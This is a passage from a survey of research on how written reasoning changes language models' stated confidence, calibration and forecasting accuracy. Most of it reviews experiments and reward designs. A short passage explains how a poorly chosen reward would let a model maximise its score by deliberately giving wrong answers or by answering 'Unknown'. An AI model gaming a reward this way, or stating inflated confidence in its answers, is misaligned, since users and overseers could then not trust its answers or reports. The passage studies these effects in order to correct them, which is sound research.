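where the sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. If 70% of the chains lead to Canberra and 30% to Sydney, and each gives its own conclusion 99%, the total for Canberra is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%. The uncertainty still exists, but it now lies in which chain the model happens to write. Someone who reads a single reply sees only the 99%.

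A model's stated confidence differs from the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. The model writes "95%" as more text, and a confident-sounding argument may well make a high number more likely. But the model can also write "60%, because the first step is a guess", even when the answer's tokens had a probability of 99%. The difference is larger for forecasts of events. If a page of reasoning about the Cavendish ends in "12%", the token probability measures how predictable that number was, and it can be 99% while the forecast stays at 12%. A rise in token probability therefore can't explain bolder forecasts by itself.

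### Questions about images

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They compared four open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without a step-by-step prompt. They tested the models on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which asks for the breed of an animal in a photograph; OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge; MathVista, which contains mathematical problems with pictures; and MMMU-Pro-Vision, which contains expert-level exam questions.

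The researchers computed seven measures of confidence. Five use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, for example by multiplying them together or measuring how spread out they are. To measure self-reported confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This measure also uses token probabilities, but they come from the model's judgement of its answer. To measure agreement, they sampled ten replies and calculated the share that gave the most common answer.

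The main score, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how well a measure ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B without and with reasoning steps.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Token probability | Self-reported | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
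| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Written reasoning steps lowered the score of the token-based measures in all 80 comparisons (five measures, four models and four datasets). Self-reported confidence improved in 6 of 16 comparisons. Agreement improved for every model on the three question-answering datasets but got worse for every model on the pet photographs, so it isn't quite as robust as the paper suggests.

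Even the best measure with reasoning steps often ranked answers less well than the best measure without them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this happened on every dataset except MathVista. On the exam questions, the gain in accuracy outweighed the worse ranking, but on the pet dataset the steps reduced both accuracy and ranking quality.

Calibration error followed a similar pattern. With written reasoning steps, it rose in 13 of 16 cases when confidence was measured by token probability, but fell in 10 of 16 for self-reported confidence and in all 16 for agreement.

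Welch and colleagues also grouped the MathVista answers by whether they were right without reasoning steps and with them. Token-based confidence tended to rise in every group, including answers that were wrong both times and answers that the steps changed from right to wrong. Self-reported confidence and agreement did not show this pattern. As one model reasoned, its confidence in its final answer rose about as fast for wrong answers as for right ones.

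### Length or the answer itself?

Replies with longer written reasoning had lower confidence on every measure, after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct. They take this as evidence that length doesn't cause the inflated confidence. The evidence is weaker than it seems because they compared replies to different questions. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more hesitant answers, so confidence could still rise as the reasoning within a single reply gets longer.

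Welch and colleagues ran a better test on 3,900 OK-VQA replies whose reasoning mentioned the final answer. They replaced each mention with a placeholder, kept the answer fixed and recomputed its probability. The prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model reached without reasoning steps. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Since the answers didn't change, the difference must come from the confidence.

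Masking helped much less on MathVista, where the ratio rose from 0.115 to 0.200, still below the 0.522 obtained without steps. A trace that ends in "two more than one" implies "3" without writing it, so masking the exact answer leaves much of the cue in place. Masking may also disrupt the calculation, since masking random tokens made the ranking worse. The mathematical results are therefore consistent with the explanation but test it only weakly.

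### The same effect without images

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found that the problem occurs in text as well as images. They gave seven models the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. Reasoning raised the average confidence of every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

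Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for five models, including Llama 3.1 8B (0.11 to 0.28), but fell for GPT-4o (0.13 to 0.11) and GPT-4o mini (0.21 to 0.18). The Brier scores of those two models also improved.

The most informative comparison uses only questions on which a model chose the same option with and without written reasoning. Accuracy is then identical, so any change in calibration comes from the confidence alone. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. So the two strongest models looked better calibrated overall because written reasoning corrected some of their answers, even though their confidence in the unchanged answers became slightly less accurate.

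One of Fu and colleagues' examples doesn't fit the explanation well. The question was which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then chose it as the exception anyway, which was correct. Its confidence was about ten points higher than when it answered directly. This single case suggests that writing out reasoning can raise confidence even when the reasoning doesn't support the answer.

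Token probability is still somewhat useful after reasoning. In another of their examples, it was 94% after a coherent but wrong argument and over 99% after correct reasoning. A user who treats both figures as near certainty will miss that difference.

### A model of early commitment

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism for stated confidence. Their commitment model has three premises:

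1. The language model settles on a hypothesis at the start, in the first few tokens of its reasoning.
2. It generates everything after that from text containing the hypothesis, so supporting statements become more likely and contradictions stay rare.
3. Its stated confidence rises with the consistency of the text, which they define as the share of tokens that support the hypothesis.

They also assume that the language model doesn't revise its hypothesis. Under this assumption, the first guess alone determines whether the answer is right, and more reasoning raises confidence without raising accuracy.

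Suppose a language model's first guess is right 60% of the time, and its stated confidence is 50% after a sentence of reasoning, 60% after a paragraph and 90% after a page. The model is 10 points underconfident after the sentence, well calibrated after the paragraph and 30 points overconfident after the page. Hiremath and Hiremath predict a U-shaped curve of this kind, in which calibration error falls and then rises. Under their premises, though, the error falls only if the model starts out underconfident, and if it starts out overconfident, more reasoning can only increase the error.

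The data come from 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a ten-metre wall if it climbs three metres each day and slips back two each night. (The answer is eight, because the frog reaches the top that day before it can slip back.) The researchers put the questions to Llama 3.1 8B three times at each of four reasoning lengths, then asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. They tested a larger model only without reasoning. In the table, mean confidence is the published accuracy plus the published gap.

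| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

The commitment model fits these results badly. As reasoning grew from light to medium to heavy, the reported calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015, but under the model it should have risen. The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest with no reasoning. Confidence rose by about three points, but accuracy rose by 28, which can't happen if the first guess determines the answer. Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the model, with slightly higher confidence and lower accuracy.

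The reported ECE values can't be right either. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, it can't be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With a mean confidence of 95.4% and an accuracy of 46.1%, ECE must be at least 0.493, but the paper reports 0.044. The accuracy and gap columns are more reliable, provided the error doesn't affect them too.

The study has weaknesses besides its inconsistent figures. Only 574 of 1,368 replies contained a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that a model may be more likely to hedge in words when its confidence is low, so the usable replies may overstate confidence. For heavy reasoning, they also told the model to try several approaches and check its work. They therefore changed more than the length of the reasoning, and they asked for the revision that the commitment model rules out.

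The prediction may still hold elsewhere. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, and larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. But that result doesn't show that an early hypothesis caused the increase.

### How firmly a first guess holds

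Better experiments have tested the premises one at a time. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examined when models settle on a wrong answer, using multiple-choice image questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning at five points, from beginning to end, and measured how it rated the options at each. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the halfway point and stayed ahead, and in the rest the model settled later.

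Before any reasoning, the right option averaged 0.285 and the wrong option that the model eventually chose averaged 0.268. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option was ahead. So in these failures the reasoning typically led the model away from a slightly better first guess, rather than entrenching a bad one.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found something similar in reasoning models, which usually made several temporary guesses before switching, often in a single step, to a stable answer. A model can therefore commit to an answer partway through its reasoning.

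In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a reasoning model a bad start. They took correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, removed the sentences that revealed the result, and placed the rest at the beginning of the model's trace. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

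A small DeepSeek-R1 model got 94.8% of the problems right with the correct start and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B got 71.4% and 37.0%. The opening clearly had a large effect, but both models sometimes recovered from the altered start, since a model that never revised would have got almost none of those problems right. Qwen3-8B also abandoned or spoiled a correct start more than a quarter of the time.

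Later checking seems to change the answer less. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that after reasoning models wrote down a candidate answer, most of their further reflection confirmed it, and that usually under 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. But the models may write pages of work before that candidate, so it is a poor measure of their first guess.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) is the most direct study of whether written reasoning confirms a model's initial belief. It measured that belief by the probabilities the model gave each option when answering directly, then examined the reasoning the model wrote. On commonsense questions, when Mistral-7B was confident in its initial answer, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and more often ended at that answer. Easy questions would produce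 much of this pattern without any bias, since there is little to say against an obviously right answer.

Giving one model a chain of thought written by another avoids part of that problem. Wan and colleagues did this in cases where the reasoning was sufficient to support an answer but the model reading it had initially preferred a different one. The table shows how often that model adopted the reasoning's conclusion.

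| Reader and dataset | Strong initial belief | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, CommonsenseQA | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo2-7B, SocialIQA | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, SocialIQA | 38% | 57% | 70% |

A reader can therefore keep its initial belief after reading an argument for a different answer, and it does so more often when the belief is stronger. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the belief or the argument was correct, because a well-informed reader should resist a bad argument. The result also complicates the commitment model, because the reader's preference appeared in its direct answers, before there was any text to be consistent with, and could override the text afterwards.

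There is also evidence that confidence can fall as reasoning gets longer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers repeatedly made models think for longer about mathematics problems. The spread of the models' answers eventually rose steeply, and accuracy fell.

### Asking for several probabilities

If a model argues for one answer in its chain of thought, an obvious remedy is to make it give probabilities for the others. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared three prompts that all let the model reason first. The first asked for an answer and a confidence, the second for the two best answers with a probability each, and the third for all plausible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. For open-ended questions, the third prompt included a "none of the above" option. The table shows averages over three multiple-choice benchmarks, two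 of them medical.

| Model and request | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one confidence | 72.0% | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1, two answers | 71.3% | 0.197 | 0.178 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4.1, all answers | 71.4% | 0.163 | 0.136 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-4B, one confidence | 53.5% | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-4B, two answers | 54.5% | 0.392 | 0.393 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-4B, all answers | 54.5% | 0.247 | 0.202 | 0.670 |

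GPT-4.1's confidence estimates improved when it gave a full set of probabilities instead of a single confidence. Writing 71.4% next to every answer would have scored 0.204, which is better than the single confidence scored but worse than the full set. The higher AUROC means that the full set also separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

Qwen3-4B had the larger fall in Brier score, but its AUROC hardly changed. Its Brier score with the full set was almost exactly the 0.248 that a constant forecast of 54.5% would have scored. Most of its improvement came from giving lower probabilities, which recalibration could have achieved.

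Much of the improvement came from requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. Without this requirement, GPT-4.1's Brier score was 0.236. Dividing the probabilities by their total afterwards brought the score to 0.159, marginally better than when the model had to make them add up to 1 itself. On open-ended questions, however, dividing afterwards made the ranking of answers worse.

The method failed on olympiad mathematics, where a calculation normally leads to one result and a model has no obvious alternative answers to list. Qwen3-4B's Brier score worsened from 0.240 to 0.298, and its accuracy dropped from 73.4% to 67.0%. Plausible alternatives are easier to list for a diagnosis or the winner of an election.

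### Asking for reasons against

Psychologists have long recommended that people "consider the opposite" before they judge, and Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1984 and 2000 in which this reduced bias. The request for two answers draws on the same idea. Considering the opposite should suit models too, because Mistral-7B wrote least about the alternatives when it was most confident.

However, prompting PaLM 2 to consider both sides made its forecasts worse, and listing reasons for "yes" and "no" made almost no difference to forecasts in Schoenegger and colleagues' second study. Both prompts did more than add counterarguments, so neither result isolates the effect of the counterarguments.

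Asking a model for counterarguments may do little to help it judge its answers, because a fluent model can argue against right answers as easily as wrong ones. The counterarguments become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer and its confidence. If they lower every confidence by ten points, calibration may improve, but the model won't get better at picking out its own mistakes. For that, the counterarguments would have to be better when the answer is wrong.

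### Agreement across samples

Measuring agreement between replies has the best evidence of the three remedies, and the formula at the start of this section explains why. Sampling ten separate replies captures the uncertainty about which chain of reasoning the model writes. If seven replies answer Canberra and three answer Sydney, agreement on Canberra is 70%, even though the model assigned 99% probability to its answer in every reply.

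Agreement among a model's replies is good evidence for an answer only if the replies are independent. Welch and colleagues had a model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, with its earlier replies still in the context. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 100% and stayed there, but accuracy did not improve. Agreement among ten answers collected this way would therefore not show that the answer was right.

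Measuring agreement takes ten times as much computation as generating one reply, but combining the remedies can reduce this. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Wang and colleagues added up the probabilities that each answer received across several replies. Using full sets of probabilities, they matched the strongest alternative's best Brier score with about a sixth of the computation.

Sampling can't reveal a mistake that every chain shares. If a model always gives the wrong answer of ten days to the frog question, agreement across ten replies will be 100%. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that their own proposal, which stops the reasoning once stated confidence exceeds agreement by too much, would fail in this case.

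For forecasts of events, agreement among replies doesn't make the outcome more certain. If ten replies each give the Cavendish a 15% chance of losing its majority, the forecast is still 15%. If five replies give 5% and five give 25%, the average is also 15%, but the spread shows that the forecast depends heavily on which argument the model happened to write.

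## Models trained to reason at length and the accuracy of their stated confidence

Most of the evidence that written reasoning inflates confidence comes from ordinary models given a step-by-step prompt. Their reasoning tends to lead directly to one answer. Reasoning models write much more and often check an answer, try a different one or go back to an earlier step, so they have more chances to find reasons for doubt.

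*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that training models to reason at length makes their stated confidence more accurate. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model reasoned about the question, assessed its own confidence and then picked one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). The table shows two of the pairs on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

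| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0.777 |

Accuracy is nearly the same within each pair, so it doesn't explain the better calibration. The Qwen model chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers, while its reasoning counterpart used a wider range. Reasoning mostly corrected the level of confidence in the Qwen pair, but in the GLM pair it also made the model much better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

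Yoon and colleagues tested the models on six datasets and report that the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 cases. Their published tables support a count of 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen has a higher ECE than its counterpart on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The rows for two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset, almost certainly because of a copying error. Without those two models, the count is 20 of 24. The main finding still holds, since the Brier score improved in all 24 cases.

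The reasoning models' advantage depends partly on how models express their confidence. When models wrote a plain number instead of choosing a level, the reasoning models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), meaning worse calibration, in three of four pairs on NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions. But their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was higher in all eight comparisons across the two factual datasets. Their advantage in ranking answers therefore seems more robust than their advantage in calibration, which matters for forecasts because forecasters usually give plain numbers.

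### Which parts of the reasoning help

Both kinds of model wrote a chain of thought, so the comparison is of long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with direct answers. To find out what made the difference, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought at eleven points from beginning to end and had the model give an answer and state its confidence at each one.

In one example, the model is asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, and it correctly answers Cleisthenes wherever its reasoning is cut off. Its confidence rises when it recalls a supporting detail, drops when it brings up Pericles and rises again once it has ruled him out. On the two factual datasets, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily as their reasoning went on. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written anything.

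The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, mostly with the help of GPT-4.1, and had the model answer again from the edited text. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning given to the model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
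| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning worsened calibration the most. With only the text that led to the final answer, the model was slightly worse calibrated than with no reasoning at all. Removing the hedges made the model more confident but no worse at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, so the hedges seem to have mainly affected its overall level of confidence.

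This experiment shows that the model's confidence responds to alternatives in the text. It is weaker evidence that weighing those alternatives made the original reasoning well calibrated, because the edit also removed most signs of doubt and shortened the text.

Models not trained to reason at length can get much of the same benefit when the prompt includes three examples of long reasoning. In a version of the test with a separate request for confidence, these examples reduced GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

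However, calibration did not consistently improve when the researchers added "Wait," to the end of the reasoning and made the model continue. Further reasoning may add little once a model has considered the plausible alternatives.

### The overconfidence that remains

Reasoning models can be better calibrated than ordinary models and still be badly overconfident. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini reasoning model on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were reasonably calibrated on easy questions and poorly calibrated on hard ones, as happens when confidence barely changes with difficulty. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by ten percentage points on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and by fifty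 points on questions it gets right 40% of the time.

This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' result, because the study had no ordinary models for comparison. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both reasoning and ordinary models. The average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. However, the models were not matched pairs, and a model can have a perfect correlation even if its stated confidence is always 20 points too high.

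Mei and colleagues also compared a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt, one asking for a confidence level at every step and one asking for five guesses. The choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration, as one would expect of models that reason regardless of the prompt.

Averaged over the datasets, Claude and o3-mini were better calibrated at higher reasoning effort, which qualifies the study's conclusion that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the ECE by 5.5%. Calibration worsened on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. More effort increased the ECE there and hardly raised accuracy.

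On questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, going from low to high effort raised the ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence, and its rise means that more reasoning increased the models' confidence in wrong answers. Confidence in answers that stayed right may also have risen, which would be an improvement.

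Obscure facts are hard to work out by reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that o4-mini's accuracy on factual questions barely changed when it wrote more than eight times as much reasoning. If a forecast depends on news that the model hasn't seen, more reasoning could raise the model's confidence without supplying the missing fact, as on SimpleQA.

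Mei and colleagues tried to improve calibration by giving the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the model, telling it to look for flaws and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. This worked for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. Asking for a review of the reasoning without mentioning flaws made average calibration slightly worse.

### Questions with several right answers

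A model can also be overconfident that it has considered everything. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to find every valid timetable under a set of constraints, or every group of numbers with a given sum. For example, three groups from the numbers 1 to 5 add up to 5: 5 alone, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. A model that lists only the first and states 95% confidence that its list is complete is overconfident, because it has found only a third of the answers.

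The researchers compared each model's confidence with the share of answers it found. On timetable problems, ordinary models with a step-by-step prompt had an expected calibration error above 78% in all three model families. The error was at least 18 points lower for reasoning models. OpenAI's o4-mini had a single-digit error, but the open reasoning models were still above 56%. The reasoning models' confidence fell as the problems got harder, while the ordinary models' confidence did not.

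The exact numbers may be somewhat misleading, because a model's confidence in its list isn't necessarily an estimate of the share of answers it found. A model might be certain that its list is incomplete and still have found 90% of the answers. Two of the three comparisons are also between different models, such as GPT-4o mini and o4-mini.

When Guan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning models at different stages, more rounds of reflection raised the share of answers found and lowered the stated confidence. This fits what Yoon and colleagues found about alternatives. A forecaster faces a similar problem when listing the ways an event could happen. A model that stops after the banana fungus and treats its list as complete will give too low a probability that the Cavendish loses its majority.

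### What the training reward encourages

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of reply that get a higher reward more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so a guess stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as the same guess stated with 10%.

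Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

When the model states its true chance of being right, p, the penalty disappears and the average reward is p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%. Giving the likelier answer earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but 0.24 if it states 95%. Giving the other answer with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

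Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer with 60% confidence would have an expected reward of −0.24, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would receive 0, so the model would maximise its reward by deliberately giving wrong answers. A logarithmic penalty can have the same effect even with the reward for correctness, because an honest answer with 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for an absurd answer.

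Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. The last column of the table gives the average for six datasets not used in training.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
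| Right or wrong, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got the same results as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA only because its accuracy rose, and got worse on the other datasets.

Most of the improvement from the Brier penalty came from lowering the model's overall stated confidence. Replacing every 100% with 63% would have lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.233 without further training. The trained model reached 0.21, so about 0.02 of the gain came from telling right answers from wrong ones. The right-or-wrong model's token probabilities were far too high, but even they partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA.

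The new reward also improved calibration more than writing about uncertainty did. The model trained with this reward normally analysed its uncertainty in writing before stating a confidence. When the researchers told it to leave out the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the right-or-wrong model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### A confidence before reasoning and another after it

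CALIBER, the method that Finlay and colleagues propose, trains a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another after it has answered. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right six times. Before reasoning, the best estimate is 75% in every attempt. Afterwards, the confidence should be high in the six successful attempts and low in the other two. Leaving out a reward for using the right format, the total is

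reward = c + [1 − (b − s)²] + [1 − (a − c)²]

where b is the confidence before reasoning, s is the share of attempts that succeed, a is the confidence after the answer, and c again marks whether the answer is right.

On mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.028 with CALIBER, 0.092 with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 0.059 with the best method that used a single confidence. With 30 billion parameters, the advantage over Damani and colleagues' reward was much smaller (0.022 against 0.029), and CALIBER's Brier score was slightly worse. The researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report and to measure its results, so the figures may be a little optimistic.

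The researchers swapped the two targets to test whether it matters which target goes with which confidence. On mathematics, the swap slightly improved the 7B model's ECE and clearly worsened the 30B model's. On all three datasets from other fields, both models did worse after the swap.

Comparing the two confidences shows how much reasoning helps to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On the other datasets, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Reasoning therefore widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, but only by about nine points.

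Training can fail if a model rarely varies its stated confidence, because the rewards then differ little and the model has little to learn from. Finlay and colleagues avoid this by first training the earlier confidence on its own. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar problem and addresses it by training models to use a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning begins.

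Good calibration on familiar problems did not guarantee good calibration on much harder ones. The 7B model got only about 5% of SimpleQA questions right, and its Brier score was 0.163 with CALIBER. Stating 5% confidence in every answer would have given a better score of about 0.05.

### From known answers to future events

Forecasting is harder to train for because a single outcome does not reliably show whether a forecast was sound. The right probability earns the best Brier reward only on average, so the training needs many questions.

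In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, usually the name of a person or place. They then trained a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, using events up to April 2025.

The right-or-wrong reward failed here as well. Chandak and colleagues use a score on which always stating 0% confidence earns 0, and the model trained only for accuracy scored below 0. Damani and colleagues' reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model trained with it unexpectedly answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, to about 40% of the questions.

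Under this formula, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns at most 0.05², or 0.0025, on average, so the model gains almost nothing by naming its best candidate instead of answering "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added another point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525 without changing which stated confidence earns the most. "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved further.

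The trained model's forecasts scored better than those of GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size, on 302 new questions about events between May and August 2025. All models received excerpts from news published at least a month before the outcome. The training also improved calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so calibration learned from forecasting can carry over to questions with known answers.

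There is less evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from questions with known answers to forecasts. Even within forecasting, training on open-ended questions alone did not improve the model's answers to yes/no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers added 2,000 yes/no questions to the final training set. A model seems to need practice with both kinds of question. For the yes/no questions, the Brier reward alone was enough, because a model can't swap the event for one that is easier to score.

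Igoe and colleagues trained models to judge hypotheses from biology experiments. They found that calibration carried over to other fields, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. If forecasting works the same way, training on known answers could correct a model's general overconfidence without making it better at distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones.

Chandak and colleagues did not test a version that answered directly, so their results show the effect of the reward but not of the reasoning. In Igoe and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with a similar reward did as well without reasoning as with it.

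### More reasoning on the same forecasts

One widely applicable warning against reasoning in forecasts probably rests on a scoring error. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five models and concluded that extended reasoning worsens calibration. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5.

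The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but its number was 50% or higher for 299 of the 300 questions. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, the study scored a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". GPT-5.2's numbers average 80.1%, and 65.3% of its answers were right, so on this reading it was still overconfident, but by about 15 points rather than 40. At least two of the other models show signs of the same error.

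Nel also did not compare one model at different levels of reasoning effort, so other differences between the models could explain the gap, just as they could for o1 and GPT-4o in Schoenegger and colleagues' study.

*FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort settings, as an agent forecasting events that happened after its training. With no reasoning, its accuracy was not especially bad, but its Brier skill score was far below zero, meaning that its Brier score was much worse than that of a simple reference forecast. The largest improvement came from allowing any reasoning at all, and the gains levelled off at the highest settings. The model spent much of its reasoning deciding what probability to give. These results are the clearest sign that the calibration benefit extends to forecasts, though recalibration might also have fixed much of the problem, since the answers were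 less bad than the probabilities.

More effort can also change which information an agent finds. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared two systems built on GPT-5.4, using questions from Polymarket. One searched and reasoned without a fixed structure, and its forecasts were much worse at low effort. The other followed a fixed structure for building a forecast and stayed accurate at low effort. At medium and high effort, it also made fewer searches than the first and still forecast better. A good procedure can apparently replace some of the reasoning a model would otherwise need to organise its work.

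Extra reasoning has inconsistent effects above the lowest effort settings. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had nine reasoning models estimate quantities and state their uncertainty at low, medium and high effort. Effort made a significant difference for four of them, but not always in the same direction, and there was no overall trend. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort and gained little after that. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid estimate in 89% of its low-effort replies because it used up its 2,000 tokens before reaching an answer.

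## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

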